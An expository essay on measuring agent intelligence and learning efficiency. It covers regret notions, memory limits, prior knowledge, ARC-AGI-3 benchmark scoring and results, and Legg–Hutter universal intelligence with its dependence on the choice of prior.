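Longer blocks give the algorithm fewer chances to learn, but reduce the share of rounds in which the opponent is still reacting to the previous block. With a million rounds, $m=1$ and blocks of 100, the bound is 20,100. The best block length gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and no algorithm can guarantee a better rate against every opponent with limited memory.

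Regret can grow more slowly when opponents are more predictable. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves a bound of order $\sqrt T$ for opponents who have limited memory, follow a fixed rule, and respond smoothly to changes in the learner's policy. The learner models the opponent's responses, follows one policy at a time for increasingly long periods, and drops a policy early if the data are inconsistent with the model.

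Low policy regret does not guarantee a good outcome, however. Arora and colleagues also showed in 2018 that if both players use stable algorithms with low ordinary regret, they have low policy regret too. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such players end up defecting, yet neither has much policy regret, because the other would have learned to defect even against a player who always cooperated.

### An auction with a moving ceiling

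Competitors' reactions also affect how to interpret results for language models. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models as merchants in a simulated market called Bazaar. In each of about 80 rounds, the model offered 24 customers a product and a price. There were 125 possible products, and the model had to infer each customer's preferences from which offers won. Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers changed their preferences without warning. Most configurations ran with ten random seeds.

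The model competed with three simple programs, each of which could make one kind of product cheaply. After winning a customer, a program raised its profit margin for that customer by \$0.50 to \$1.50. After losing, it cut the margin by \$0.25 to \$0.75, but never below \$1.

Ahmed and colleagues measured regret against the most that a merchant who knew the customers' preferences could have earned, given the competitors' actual offers. Suppose the best competing offer is worth \$8 more to a customer than its price. If the customer values the model's best product at \$100 and it costs \$80 to make, the model could charge just under \$92 and earn almost \$12. Charging \$85 earns \$5, for a regret of about \$7, while losing the customer gives a regret of about \$12. Efficiency is the profit earned divided by the maximum possible profit.

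| Merchant | Profit | Ceiling | Efficiency | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (default) | \$2,769 | \$9,399 | 0.295 | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default) | \$2,614 | \$8,443 | 0.310 | 77.9% |
| Opus 4.6 (most thinking) | \$2,976 | \$9,281 | 0.321 | 67.8% |

With default settings, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was more efficient than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, although Opus earned more. Gemini won more auctions, which made its competitors cut their prices and left less profit available. When Ahmed and colleagues removed this effect by giving every model the same typical competing offers, Opus was more efficient, scoring 0.293 to Gemini's 0.276. The difference between the two default models is small compared with the variation between runs, so the efficiency scores are not good evidence that either is the better merchant. With more thinking, Opus led on both measures.

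The ceiling is also higher than any merchant could reach over a whole game, because it takes the competitors' offers in each round as given, as ordinary regret does. A merchant who won every profitable auction would have made the competitors cut their margins, so some of the missing two-thirds of the profit was never available. Since every model started in the same market, profit is the simpler way to rank them. Thompson sampling, run separately for each customer, earned \$1,426, a benchmark that a real learner reached.

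### When none of the agent's models is right

The optimal policy can be out of reach even if nothing reacts to the agent. An agent can consider only models it has the computing power to use, and the true environment may not be among them. Vanessa Kosoy discusses this problem in a 2023 overview of the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme on the mathematics of intelligent agents. The problem is worse when several agents interact. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, the calculation never ends.

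Agnostic regret bounds allow for this by adding a term for the error in the agent's models. If $\mathcal H$ is the set of models, $\mu^\star$ the true environment and $d$ a measure of distance between environments, such a bound has the form

$$R_T\le o(T)+T\,\inf_{\mu\in\mathcal H}d(\mu,\mu^\star).$$

The first term covers the usual losses from learning. The second grows linearly, at a rate set by the distance from the truth to the nearest model. Suppose every model of the alternating machines assumes that each machine pays at a constant rate. The nearest model gives both machines a rate of 0.5, which is wrong by 0.1 on every pull. The agent earns about 0.5 per pull when 0.6 is available, so it loses about 100,000 payoffs in a million pulls. More data will not reduce this loss unless the agent gets new models.

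Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, proved a bound of this kind for agents that estimate values as weighted sums of $d$ features. They measure the error in the value estimates instead of the distance between environments. Take any value function the agent can represent, apply one step of the Bellman equation, and find the closest function the agent can represent to the result. The largest remaining error is the inherent Bellman error, $\mathcal I$. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, regret is at most of order

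$$Hd\sqrt K+H\sqrt d\,\mathcal I K,$$

ignoring logarithms. With 20 steps, 10 features, values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and an error of 0.001, the linear term is about 0.06 per episode. The other term falls to the same level after about 10 million episodes, so from then on most of the bound comes from the features and not from lack of experience.

Zanette and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the linear term. Whether we should call the loss a failure depends on whether we are evaluating the learning algorithm or the complete agent. The algorithm may be doing as well as its features allow, even if the agent is worse than one with better features.

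An agent can have sublinear regret even if its model is wrong. If it thinks two machines pay 0.9 and 0.1 when they really pay 0.6 and 0.5, it still chooses the better machine every time. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) gives examples in which regret is sublinear even though the model's error is larger than the gap between the best action and the next best.

In Kosoy's own approach, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave part of the environment unspecified, and the agent is instead compared with the best reward that the hypothesis guarantees. For example, the hypothesis "each machine pays with probability at least 0.4 on every pull" is true of the alternating machines. It guarantees 0.4 per pull, so an agent earning 0.5 has no regret. Such a guarantee holds even if the agent knows only part of the environment, but it is easy to meet if the hypothesis is vague.

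### Agents with too little memory

An agent can also have the right model but lack the memory to store what it learns. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) argues that persistent regret is normal for such an agent. It describes a benchmark by its learning target, which is the information that the benchmark policy has and the agent must learn. If the target is fixed and the agent has enough memory, the amount to learn is limited and the average regret per step can fall to zero.

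Their example is a sequence of bits in which each bit differs from the one before with a fixed probability $p$. The agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Suppose $p$ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2. An agent that knows $p$ predicts a change when $p$ is 0.9 and a repeat when it is 0.2. It is right 85% of the time on average. An agent with unlimited memory can estimate $p$ from the sequence and eventually do as well.

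An agent with one bit of memory can store the latest bit but not an estimate of $p$. If it relies on its prior, in which changes have an average probability of 0.55, it always predicts a change. It is right 90% or 20% of the time, depending on the case, which averages 55%, so its average regret stays at 0.30 per prediction however long it runs. Some other one-bit rules do slightly better, but none can match the informed agent in both cases. To do that, the agent would always have to predict the opposite of the latest bit in one case and repeat it in the other, and it has no memory left to record which case it is in.

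A second bit of memory can record whether the last two bits differed. If the agent predicts that the same thing will happen again, it is right 82% or 68% of the time, an average of 75%. Regret falls to 0.10 per prediction, so most of the one-bit agent's loss was due to its lack of memory.

Kumar and colleagues propose maximising long-run average reward subject to a limit on computation. By this standard, a one-bit agent fails only to the extent that another one-bit agent could do better. This separates the effects of poor learning from those of a small budget, but the best result for a given budget is rarely known outside small examples. The standard also does not measure the loss caused by the budget itself, which may have been a poor design choice.

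They also suggest that a learning target is useful if an agent that knows it can act on it efficiently and perform well, and if a learner can acquire enough of it in a reasonable time. A learner can't learn enough of the full list of future coin tosses, so persistent regret against that target doesn't mean the agent has failed. An empty target has the opposite problem, because the agent has nothing to learn and has no regret from the start.

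### Judging an agent from where it is

Bowling and Elelimy propose dropping the optimal policy as a benchmark for continual learning. Instead, they ask whether the agent would have done better to change its behaviour in the situations it actually reached. A deviation $\phi$ is a systematic change to the agent's policies, such as replacing all of them with one fixed policy. Let $G_t(\sigma)$ be the discounted reward that the agent can expect over a long horizon from step $t$, given its real history up to then, if it keeps using its learning algorithm $\sigma$. If $\phi(\sigma)$ is the same algorithm with the deviation applied, the deviation regret over $T$ steps is

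$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[G_t(\phi(\sigma))-G_t(\sigma)\bigr].$$

An agent is hindsight rational if this falls to zero, or below, for every deviation in a chosen set.

Each comparison starts from the agent's real history, but the environment can react to the deviation from then on. The measure therefore detects the mistake of always defecting against tit for tat. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a long horizon, continued defection is worth 2, while switching to cooperation is worth 5.4, because the opponent starts cooperating after one round. Policy regret would replay the whole game from the beginning, which Bowling and Elelimy avoid because nobody can know what would have happened in a history the agent never reached. If the agent's choices are random enough, one can estimate the effect of a deviation by reweighting the agent's experience.

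Because the comparison starts from the agent's real history, deviation regret, like asymptotic optimality, does not penalise an agent for having fallen into a trap. Bowling and Elelimy concede that deviation regret does not rank agents, since two agents may end up in very different situations. They see it as a test of whether an agent is adapting well, and accept that leaderboards may still need expected reward.

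It also does not remove the problem of limited memory. When $p$ is 0.2, the one-bit agent that always predicts a change would do much better by always predicting a repeat. The agent's deviation regret persists because it cannot store the evidence for switching.

In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) replace the single score with ten desirable properties, including keeping useful skills, remaining able to learn, and staying within declared limits on storage and computation. The limits matter because an agent can avoid forgetting by storing all its experience or adding a new model for every task, which shifts the difficulty to storage and computation. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which one agent showed all ten properties during a single uninterrupted run.

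Such a list helps diagnose why an agent performs badly, but it doesn't show how much each property matters. Kumar and colleagues had already criticised separate tests of memory and adaptability for this reason. An agent that forgets something it will never need again loses no reward, but it would do worse on a test of retention.

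## Prior knowledge and sample efficiency

An agent can keep its losses low by learning fast or by knowing a lot at the start. In a single environment, neither regret nor sample complexity separates the two.

### The agent that already knows

A player who is told beforehand which slot machine is better has zero regret over the 1,000 pulls. Partial knowledge also helps. Russo and Van Roy showed that in bandits, a bound on average regret scales as the square root of the entropy of the prior, which measures in bits the player's uncertainty about which machine is better. If each machine is equally likely to be better, the entropy is 1 bit. If the player is 99% sure, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and the bound shrinks to 28% of its size at 1 bit. If the player is certain, both the entropy and the bound are zero.

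The standard reply, that a guarantee must cover a whole class, rules out an agent built with the combination of a single safe, but it works less well against an agent that stores many combinations. Suppose safes carry serial numbers and the class consists of 100 particular safes. A builder can store all 100 combinations in the agent, which then opens every safe at the first attempt without learning anything. To rule out this agent, the class has to include every possible pairing of serial numbers with combinations, but then the serial numbers are useless and no agent can do better than trying combinations one after another.

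The more interesting classes lie in between. Suppose the maker uses one formula, out of 50 possible ones, to derive every safe's combination from its serial number. An agent that has the list of formulas can try them in turn. Each wrong attempt rules out at least one formula, so the agent makes at most 49 wrong attempts, however many safes it meets. An agent without the list needs about 5,000 attempts on average for the first safe alone. The first agent learns which formula applies, but most of its advantage comes from the list, which its builder supplied.

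So an agent with a guarantee over a large class can't be relying on stored answers, but it can still rely on stored assumptions, and it could hardly do without them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) takes the main message of the No Free Lunch theorem to be that one has to assume something about data to learn from it.

### A password that can only be guessed

Kosoy uses a password game to show that a good learner can be slow when the class includes every environment that a short program can describe, even if none of them has traps. One might expect this class to be a neutral choice that allows quick learning, because a short description leaves little to find out.

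The password consists of $n+1$ binary digits. The agent types one digit per step, and nothing happens until it has typed the last one. If every digit is right, the agent reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it stays. If any digit is wrong, the agent starts again from the first digit, with no hint about which digit was wrong.

There are $2^{n+1}$ possible passwords. If all are equally likely, an agent that never repeats an entry needs $2^n+\tfrac12$ attempts on average, and no agent can do better. Yet the game is short to describe, since a program for it needs only the fixed rules and the $n+1$ digits. An agent that knows the password can also get from any state to any other in at most $2n+1$ steps, even after a wrong first digit.

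The game therefore rules out a bound of the form

$$R_T \le \tilde O\!\left(L^{\alpha} D^{\beta}\, T^{\,\delta}\right),\qquad \delta<1,$$

where $L$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, $D$ is the diameter, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ are constants, and the tilde hides logarithms. Take a password of 40 digits, $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\delta=\tfrac12$. After $2^{39}$ steps, or about 550 billion, the agent has had time to try only 1.25% of the passwords, so it has probably earned nothing, and its expected regret is about 540 billion. The formula, without constants, allows about 2.3 billion. Other exponents only change how long the password has to be before the bound fails.

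The bound for UCRL2 still holds because it grows with the number of states, and this game has over a trillion states, one for every partial entry. But the bound does not depend on how simple the rules are.

High regret in this game is also not evidence of low ability, because a mechanical counter that starts at all zeros and counts up does as well, on average, as any reasoner could.

### Counting the password as noise

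Kosoy's proposal is to treat the password as chance and not as something the agent should have learned. This changes the benchmark in the same way as the coin toss did in the two-button example. In the password game, the benchmark would know the rules but not the digits. For a password of 10 digits and a long run, the average losses are:

| Agent | Attempts | Regret against a player who knows the password | Regret against the best player who doesn't |
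|---|---|---|---|
| Tries each password once, in random order | 512.5 | 5,115 | 0 |
| Guesses at random, with repeats | 1,024 | 10,230 | 5,115 |
| Built with this password | 1 | 0 | −5,115 |

The last column seems fairer to me because it penalises the second agent only for forgetting what it had tried, and the built-in answer appears as a negative number instead of a perfect score.

Outside such a simple game, someone has to decide which facts are noise. Kosoy suggests a tool from algorithmic statistics. Split the description of the environment into a program and an input for it, with a total length within a small allowance $c$ of the shortest possible. The length $P$ of the shortest program that allows such a split measures the structured information, and the rest is random. In the password game, the program contains the rules and the input contains the digits. Kosoy then hopes for a bound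 such as

$$R_T \le \tilde O\!\left(P^{\alpha}\, 2^{\eta (L+c-P)} D^{\beta}\, T^{\,\delta}\right),$$

with $\eta$ another constant. Regret could then grow exponentially with the random information but only polynomially with the structure. This is a research goal and not a theorem, and the split depends on the choice of $c$.

The split also ignores how easily an agent can discover the random part. Suppose a display shows how many of the leading digits were right after each failed entry. Every failure now reveals at least one more digit, so the agent needs at most 11 attempts for 10 digits, and 6 on average. The digits are as random as before, so the formula still contains the exponential factor, even though the agent no longer needs exponential time. A bound like this would hold for the easier game but would be far too high.

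### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet describes the same problem in the evaluation of AI systems. A developer can give a system high skill at any one task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that are useful elsewhere, because nobody is born knowing the game. We can't infer such abilities from a program that plays equally well.

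He therefore defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. In his formalism, an intelligent system produces a "skill program", a frozen set of abilities for one task, much as a learning algorithm produces a policy. Without its weights for different tasks and courses of training, the measure has the form

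$$\text{average over tasks of}\quad \text{skill}\times\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge}+\text{experience}}.$$

Each quantity in the fraction is a share of the information in the shortest good solution. Prior knowledge is the share the system had at the start, and experience is the share it gained in training. Generalisation difficulty is the share missing from the simplest program that handles the training cases perfectly. If two systems reach the same skill on the same task with experience of 0.1 each, but the first has prior knowledge of 0.1 and the second has 0.8, the first scores 4.5 times as high.

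Opening a single safe gets no weight in Chollet's measure. "Dial the number that worked" is a perfect solution both in training and afterwards, so the task's generalisation difficulty is zero. Chollet and Kosoy thus treat arbitrary facts similarly when an agent can only look them up or find them by chance.

The formula is hard to apply because no program can compute the length of the shortest program for an arbitrary task. In practice, *On the Measure of Intelligence* recommends controlling prior knowledge instead of measuring it, by using tests that assume only what people are born knowing. It lists four kinds of this "core knowledge": objects and elementary physics, agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. It acknowledges that psychologists have not settled the exact list.

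It is also hard to decide what to discount. Chollet discounts innate knowledge about the world but not innate strategies for learning, because he regards those strategies as part of intelligence. He admits that the boundary is partly subjective. The brain's navigation machinery, for instance, could count as either. The list of 50 formulas for the safes is similarly ambiguous, since it could be called knowledge about safes or a good method for learning to open them.

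Experience is no easier to define. *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue from 2024, asks what kind of efficiency Chollet has in mind. It doubts that intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use, and did not claim it was the only valid one.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a test of this kind in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 short games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell, but nobody tells them the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones require players to combine what they learned in the earlier ones. The designers kept 110 games private and made them unlike the 25 public ones, so that a developer can't succeed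 by storing solutions.

The score depends on how many actions an agent takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent completes it in $a$, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives it

$$\min\left\{1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right\}.$$

With a baseline of 10 actions, an agent that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Because the ratio of baseline actions to actions taken is squared, blind search scores close to zero. Official tests also stop the agent at five times the baseline, where a completed level scores 4%.

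Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so an agent that matches people on the first four and never finishes the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. The final score is the average over games.

The baseline was originally the second-best player's action count on each level. As ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, this made scores depend partly on luck, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice made the lowest action count unreachable. The foundation switched to the median player and raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%, so that excellent play on other levels can make up for one weak level. If the second-best player needs 10 actions, the median player 16 and the agent 20, switching to the median raises the agent's score for the level from 25% to 64%. Actual totals changed by only about half a percentage point.

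The median covers only players who completed the level. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. In its data for the public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The baseline is therefore harder to match than a typical player's performance.

At launch, every frontier model scored below 1%. That changed within months:

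| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard set-up | Provider's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The July figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the December figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

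ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also compares action counts directly. In the provider's set-up at maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 98.6%, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Most of this lead is not reflected in the score, because an agent reaches the cap with only about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. Once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, although ARC Prize had expected a gap in action efficiency to remain even after AI could finish the games.

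### What an action count leaves out

Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between them. In the standard set-up, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. Its run with half the human number of actions cost \$17,332, or about \$315 for each of 55 games, while human participants received about \$13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Replacing trials with computation is well worth it when trials are scarce or risky, as they are for a robot that might break something or a doctor trying treatments. But the action count doesn't measure how well an agent uses a given amount of computation.

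A run with more reasoning can cost less. Astra's standard run cost \$26,098 at maximum effort and \$49,791 with no reasoning. The provider's set-up used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than the standard one on the games that Astra solved with both.

That saving came from software around the model. The model's weights were the same in both set-ups, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% can't be due to a difference in what it learned before the test. The gap resembles the one between the one-bit and two-bit predictors in the previous section, which differed in what they could remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) likewise attributes an earlier model's improvement to the software around it, which retained reasoning and condensed histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*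 puts the resulting score at 38.3% and reports Chollet's view that general settings open to all users are fair, whereas software made for the benchmark is not.

His distinction matters because special software can contain the answers. With software that researchers had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The knowledge came from the researchers, much as the first safe agent's combination came from its builder.

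Repeated runs can also hide experience. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. For their 99% result, they used a second model to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the better score. The final figure leaves out the actions in the discarded runs, though in a real environment those actions would have been losses too.

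Pretraining is the largest omission from an agent's sample count. A model has already trained on an enormous amount of text and may have practised on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, while solving an earlier ARC puzzle, used ARC's number codes for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The benchmark's designers consider this strong evidence that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material.

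Opus 5 raises a similar question, because Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, its gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it scored below the predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. According to The Decoder, Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on this genre of game, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

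Human players also start with a lifetime of experience. Because the games are private and new, Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game of this type from fewer actions than people need. Chollet's definition also covers how much experience went into acquiring that ability, and the result is not evidence that Astra needed as little as a person does.

Regret in bandit tasks is ambiguous in the same way for pretrained models. A model that always chooses the left slot machine has no regret if that machine happens to be better. Swapping the machines and playing again can reveal this habit. Averaged over the two games, the model does no better than choosing at random on every pull, while a player who explores first and then commits does equally well in both.

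The Bazaar results from the previous section lack such a control. Opus 4.6 earned more than Thompson sampling, but it may have pooled what it learned about different customers, which Thompson sampling could not do. Its lead could therefore come from prior knowledge, better learning or both.

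## Scores across many environments

Testing an agent in many environments reduces the influence of luck and built-in answers, but an evaluator must then combine the results into one statement about general ability. The evaluator can take a weighted average of the results or look for an upper limit on the agent's losses that holds in every environment of a class.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known average in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a measure that would apply to people, dogs, robots and chatbots. A score like IQ, which compares a person with other people, would not work for machines, because some may be many orders of magnitude better than others and any comparison group would keep changing as technology improved.

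Legg and Hutter collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They express goals as rewards because animals and most machines cannot understand a task explained in words. The drawback is that the score combines the agent's ability to work out what the task is with its ability to do it.

In the version that Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use, the score of an agent $\pi$ is

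$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

The sum covers every computable environment, roughly every one that a computer program can simulate. $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the agent's expected discounted reward in environment $\nu$, counted from the first step and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight $w(\nu)$ is usually $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. Simpler environments therefore get more weight, and adding ten bits to $K(\nu)$ divides the weight by about a thousand.

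Here $\pi$ can depend on the whole history, so it is a learning algorithm, and the reward it loses while learning lowers its score. Suppose the class contains one safe for each of 10,000 combinations, all with equal weight, and the agent gets a reward of 1 each time it dials the right combination. With a discount factor of 0.9999, an agent that tries the combinations in order and then repeats the one that worked scores 0.63. An agent that guesses at random until it succeeds, without remembering its failures, scores 0.50. Both end with the same policy on any safe, so they would get the same score if only the final policy were scored. An agent that always dials one stored combination scores 0.0001.

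The score also depends on how heavily the measure discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first agent's score drops to 0.01, because on most safes the reward comes so late that it is discounted to almost nothing.

Hutter had earlier described AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with the weights $w(\nu)$ as its beliefs, updates them by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, still use AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI*. They explain that other agents can earn more reward in some environments, but none earns more on average under the same prior. No program can exactly compute AIXI's actions or the score itself.

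An agent could still get a high score on this measure by using stored answers, although covering a wide range of environments would take a very large table. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could come close to AIXI by looking up what AIXI would do in the first $k$ steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, a table for 44 steps is enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. Even if the agent can receive only two different signals at each step, that table needs about 18 trillion entries.

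### Bayesian regret is expected reward in another form

Bayesian regret averages the reward lost instead of the reward earned. Let $B_T(\nu)$ be the most reward that any policy can expect in environment $\nu$ over $T$ steps. Then

$$\mathrm{BR}_T(\pi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,R_T(\pi,\nu)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,B_T(\nu)-\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right].$$

As in a single environment, the benchmark's expected total reward does not depend on the agent. For a fixed prior and period, the agent with the lowest Bayesian regret is therefore the one with the highest expected total reward. The same is true for discounted reward. AIXI maximises expected discounted reward under its own prior, so it also has the lowest possible discounted Bayesian regret under that prior.

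A guarantee for every environment can rank agents differently. For example, suppose two players face two games of 1,000 pulls each. The slot machines pay with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 in one game, and 0.9 and 0.5 in the other. Both players try each machine a fixed number of times and then commit to the one that paid more.

| Trials of each machine | Regret at 0.6 and 0.5 | Regret at 0.9 and 0.5 | Average, equal weights | Average, 95% weight on the first game | Worst case |
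|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| 100 | 16 | 40 | 28 | 17 | 40 |

With equal weights, the player with 50 trials has the lower regret and earns about 730 payoffs on average, compared with 722 for the player with 100 trials. If 95% of the weight is on the first game, the player with 100 trials does better. The player with 50 trials does better in the worst case, whatever the weights.

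If the weights are real frequencies, as in a casino where 19 out of 20 pairs of machines are closely matched, someone who plays many games should use the average. Without such frequencies, the average depends on someone's choice of weights. The worst case requires no weights, but one rare game can decide the ranking.

With discounting, the agent with the highest average score may never find the best option. Leike gives an example, with numbers added here. One slot machine always pays 0.99. Of 100 others, one always pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent does best on average by staying with the first machine forever. It loses 0.01 on every pull compared with the good machine, so its regret grows linearly. Thompson sampling tries the others until it finds the good one, and loses about 50 in total. Staying put loses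 only 1 over the first 100 pulls, but after about 5,000 pulls it has lost more than Thompson sampling.

The two approaches are connected, however. Regret is never negative when the benchmark is the best policy for each environment, so no single term in the average can exceed the whole:

$$R_T(\pi,\mu)\le \frac{\mathrm{BR}_T(\pi)}{w(\mu)}.$$

If an agent's average regret is 10, its regret in an environment with a weight of 0.1 is at most 100. For an environment whose shortest program has 100 bits, the limit is about $10^{30}$ times the average. A good average over all computable environments therefore guarantees almost nothing about the agent's regret in any particular complicated environment over a realistic period. Conversely, a limit that holds in every environment also holds for the average under every prior.

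### The choice of universal machine

The length $K$ of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. Any such machine can simulate another with a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine changes $K$ by at most a constant. This is harmless for prediction, because the number of errors made by a predictor that uses these weights is at most a multiple of $K$, and changing the machine changes that limit by at most a constant.

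Leike and Hutter showed that nothing similar holds for agents that act. An agent that avoids an action may never learn what its effects would have been, whereas a predictor sees the right answer whatever it predicted.

Suppose the agent with the highest score under some prior begins by pressing a left button. In one environment, pressing left first gives a reward of 0 forever, and any other first action gives 1 forever. A second prior could put 99.9% of its weight on this environment and divide the remaining 0.1% among all environments in the old proportions. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so the new prior is as universal as the old one. The originally best agent now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

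A bad prior can also spoil the agent's own decisions. Suppose an ideal Bayesian agent gives a 99% probability to the hypothesis that pulling the right-hand slot machine ends all reward forever, while pulling the left-hand one is safe. The left machine pays the same whether or not the hypothesis is true, so pulling it leaves the agent's belief at 99%. By its estimate, the left machine is worth 0.5 per pull and the right one at most 0.01, so the agent never tries the right machine, even if it pays 0.9.

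For any computable policy and any small $\varepsilon$, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy for as long as it expects the policy to earn more than $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong. With the matching prior, AIXI is right a third of the time, while random guessing is right half the time. Other dogmatic priors can bring AIXI's score under the original prior arbitrarily close to the lowest that any agent can get. There is also a prior under which "do nothing" is almost the most intelligent policy possible.

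Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind such priors unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. One could require that short programs be enough to translate between any acceptable machine and an ordinary one. That would exclude another of their constructions, the indifference prior, for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. Every program there begins with $m$ bits that scramble the agent's actions, so all agents get the same score. If $m$ is 1,000, every program is at least 1,000 bits long, which is easy to recognise as odd.

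The dogmatic prior is harder to exclude because, at $\varepsilon=0.001$, an ordinary program needs only about 10 extra bits to run on the dogmatic machine, and the translator in the other direction is also short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing". The requirement also assumes that somebody has already chosen the ordinary machine. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by having universal machines simulate one another at random and looking for each one's long-run share, but Leike and Hutter report that no stable set of shares exists.

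Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They suggest training on as much data as possible from sources of interest, which would replace an abstract prior with one shaped by the world the agent will work in. They also mention the objection that performance averaged over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for our world. I think a Legg–Hutter score is best treated like optimisation power in bits, which means little until someone states the default distribution. The score is well defined once its prior is stated.

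### Why every agent is Pareto optimal

One could try to avoid weights by using a weaker criterion, Pareto optimality. An agent is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In a small class, this excludes some agents. For example, a player who tries each slot machine 200 times has regrets of 21 and 80 in the two games above, and is not Pareto optimal because the player with 50 trials does better in both.

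Over all computable environments, the criterion excludes no agent. Leike and Hutter prove this with "buddy environments", which reward whoever acts as a given agent would. One such environment shows that the player with 50 trials is not at least as good everywhere as the player with 200. Both players alternate between the machines at first, starting on the left. For the first 101 pulls, the environment produces a fixed list of payoffs, whatever the player does, with the left machine ahead after 100. The first player then commits to the left machine and is still pulling it at pull 102, while the second is still alternating and pulls the right one. From then on, the environment always pays 1 to a player who pulled right at pull 102 and 0 to any other, so the second player does better.

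The argument works for any two agents whose behaviour differs in a way that affects their rewards. The buddy environment stores only a finite list and one action, so it is computable even if the agent isn't. Leike extends the proof to agents that choose at random, by rewarding an action that one agent is more likely to take than the other. Since these environments need only finitely many states, the result also holds in much smaller classes of environments.

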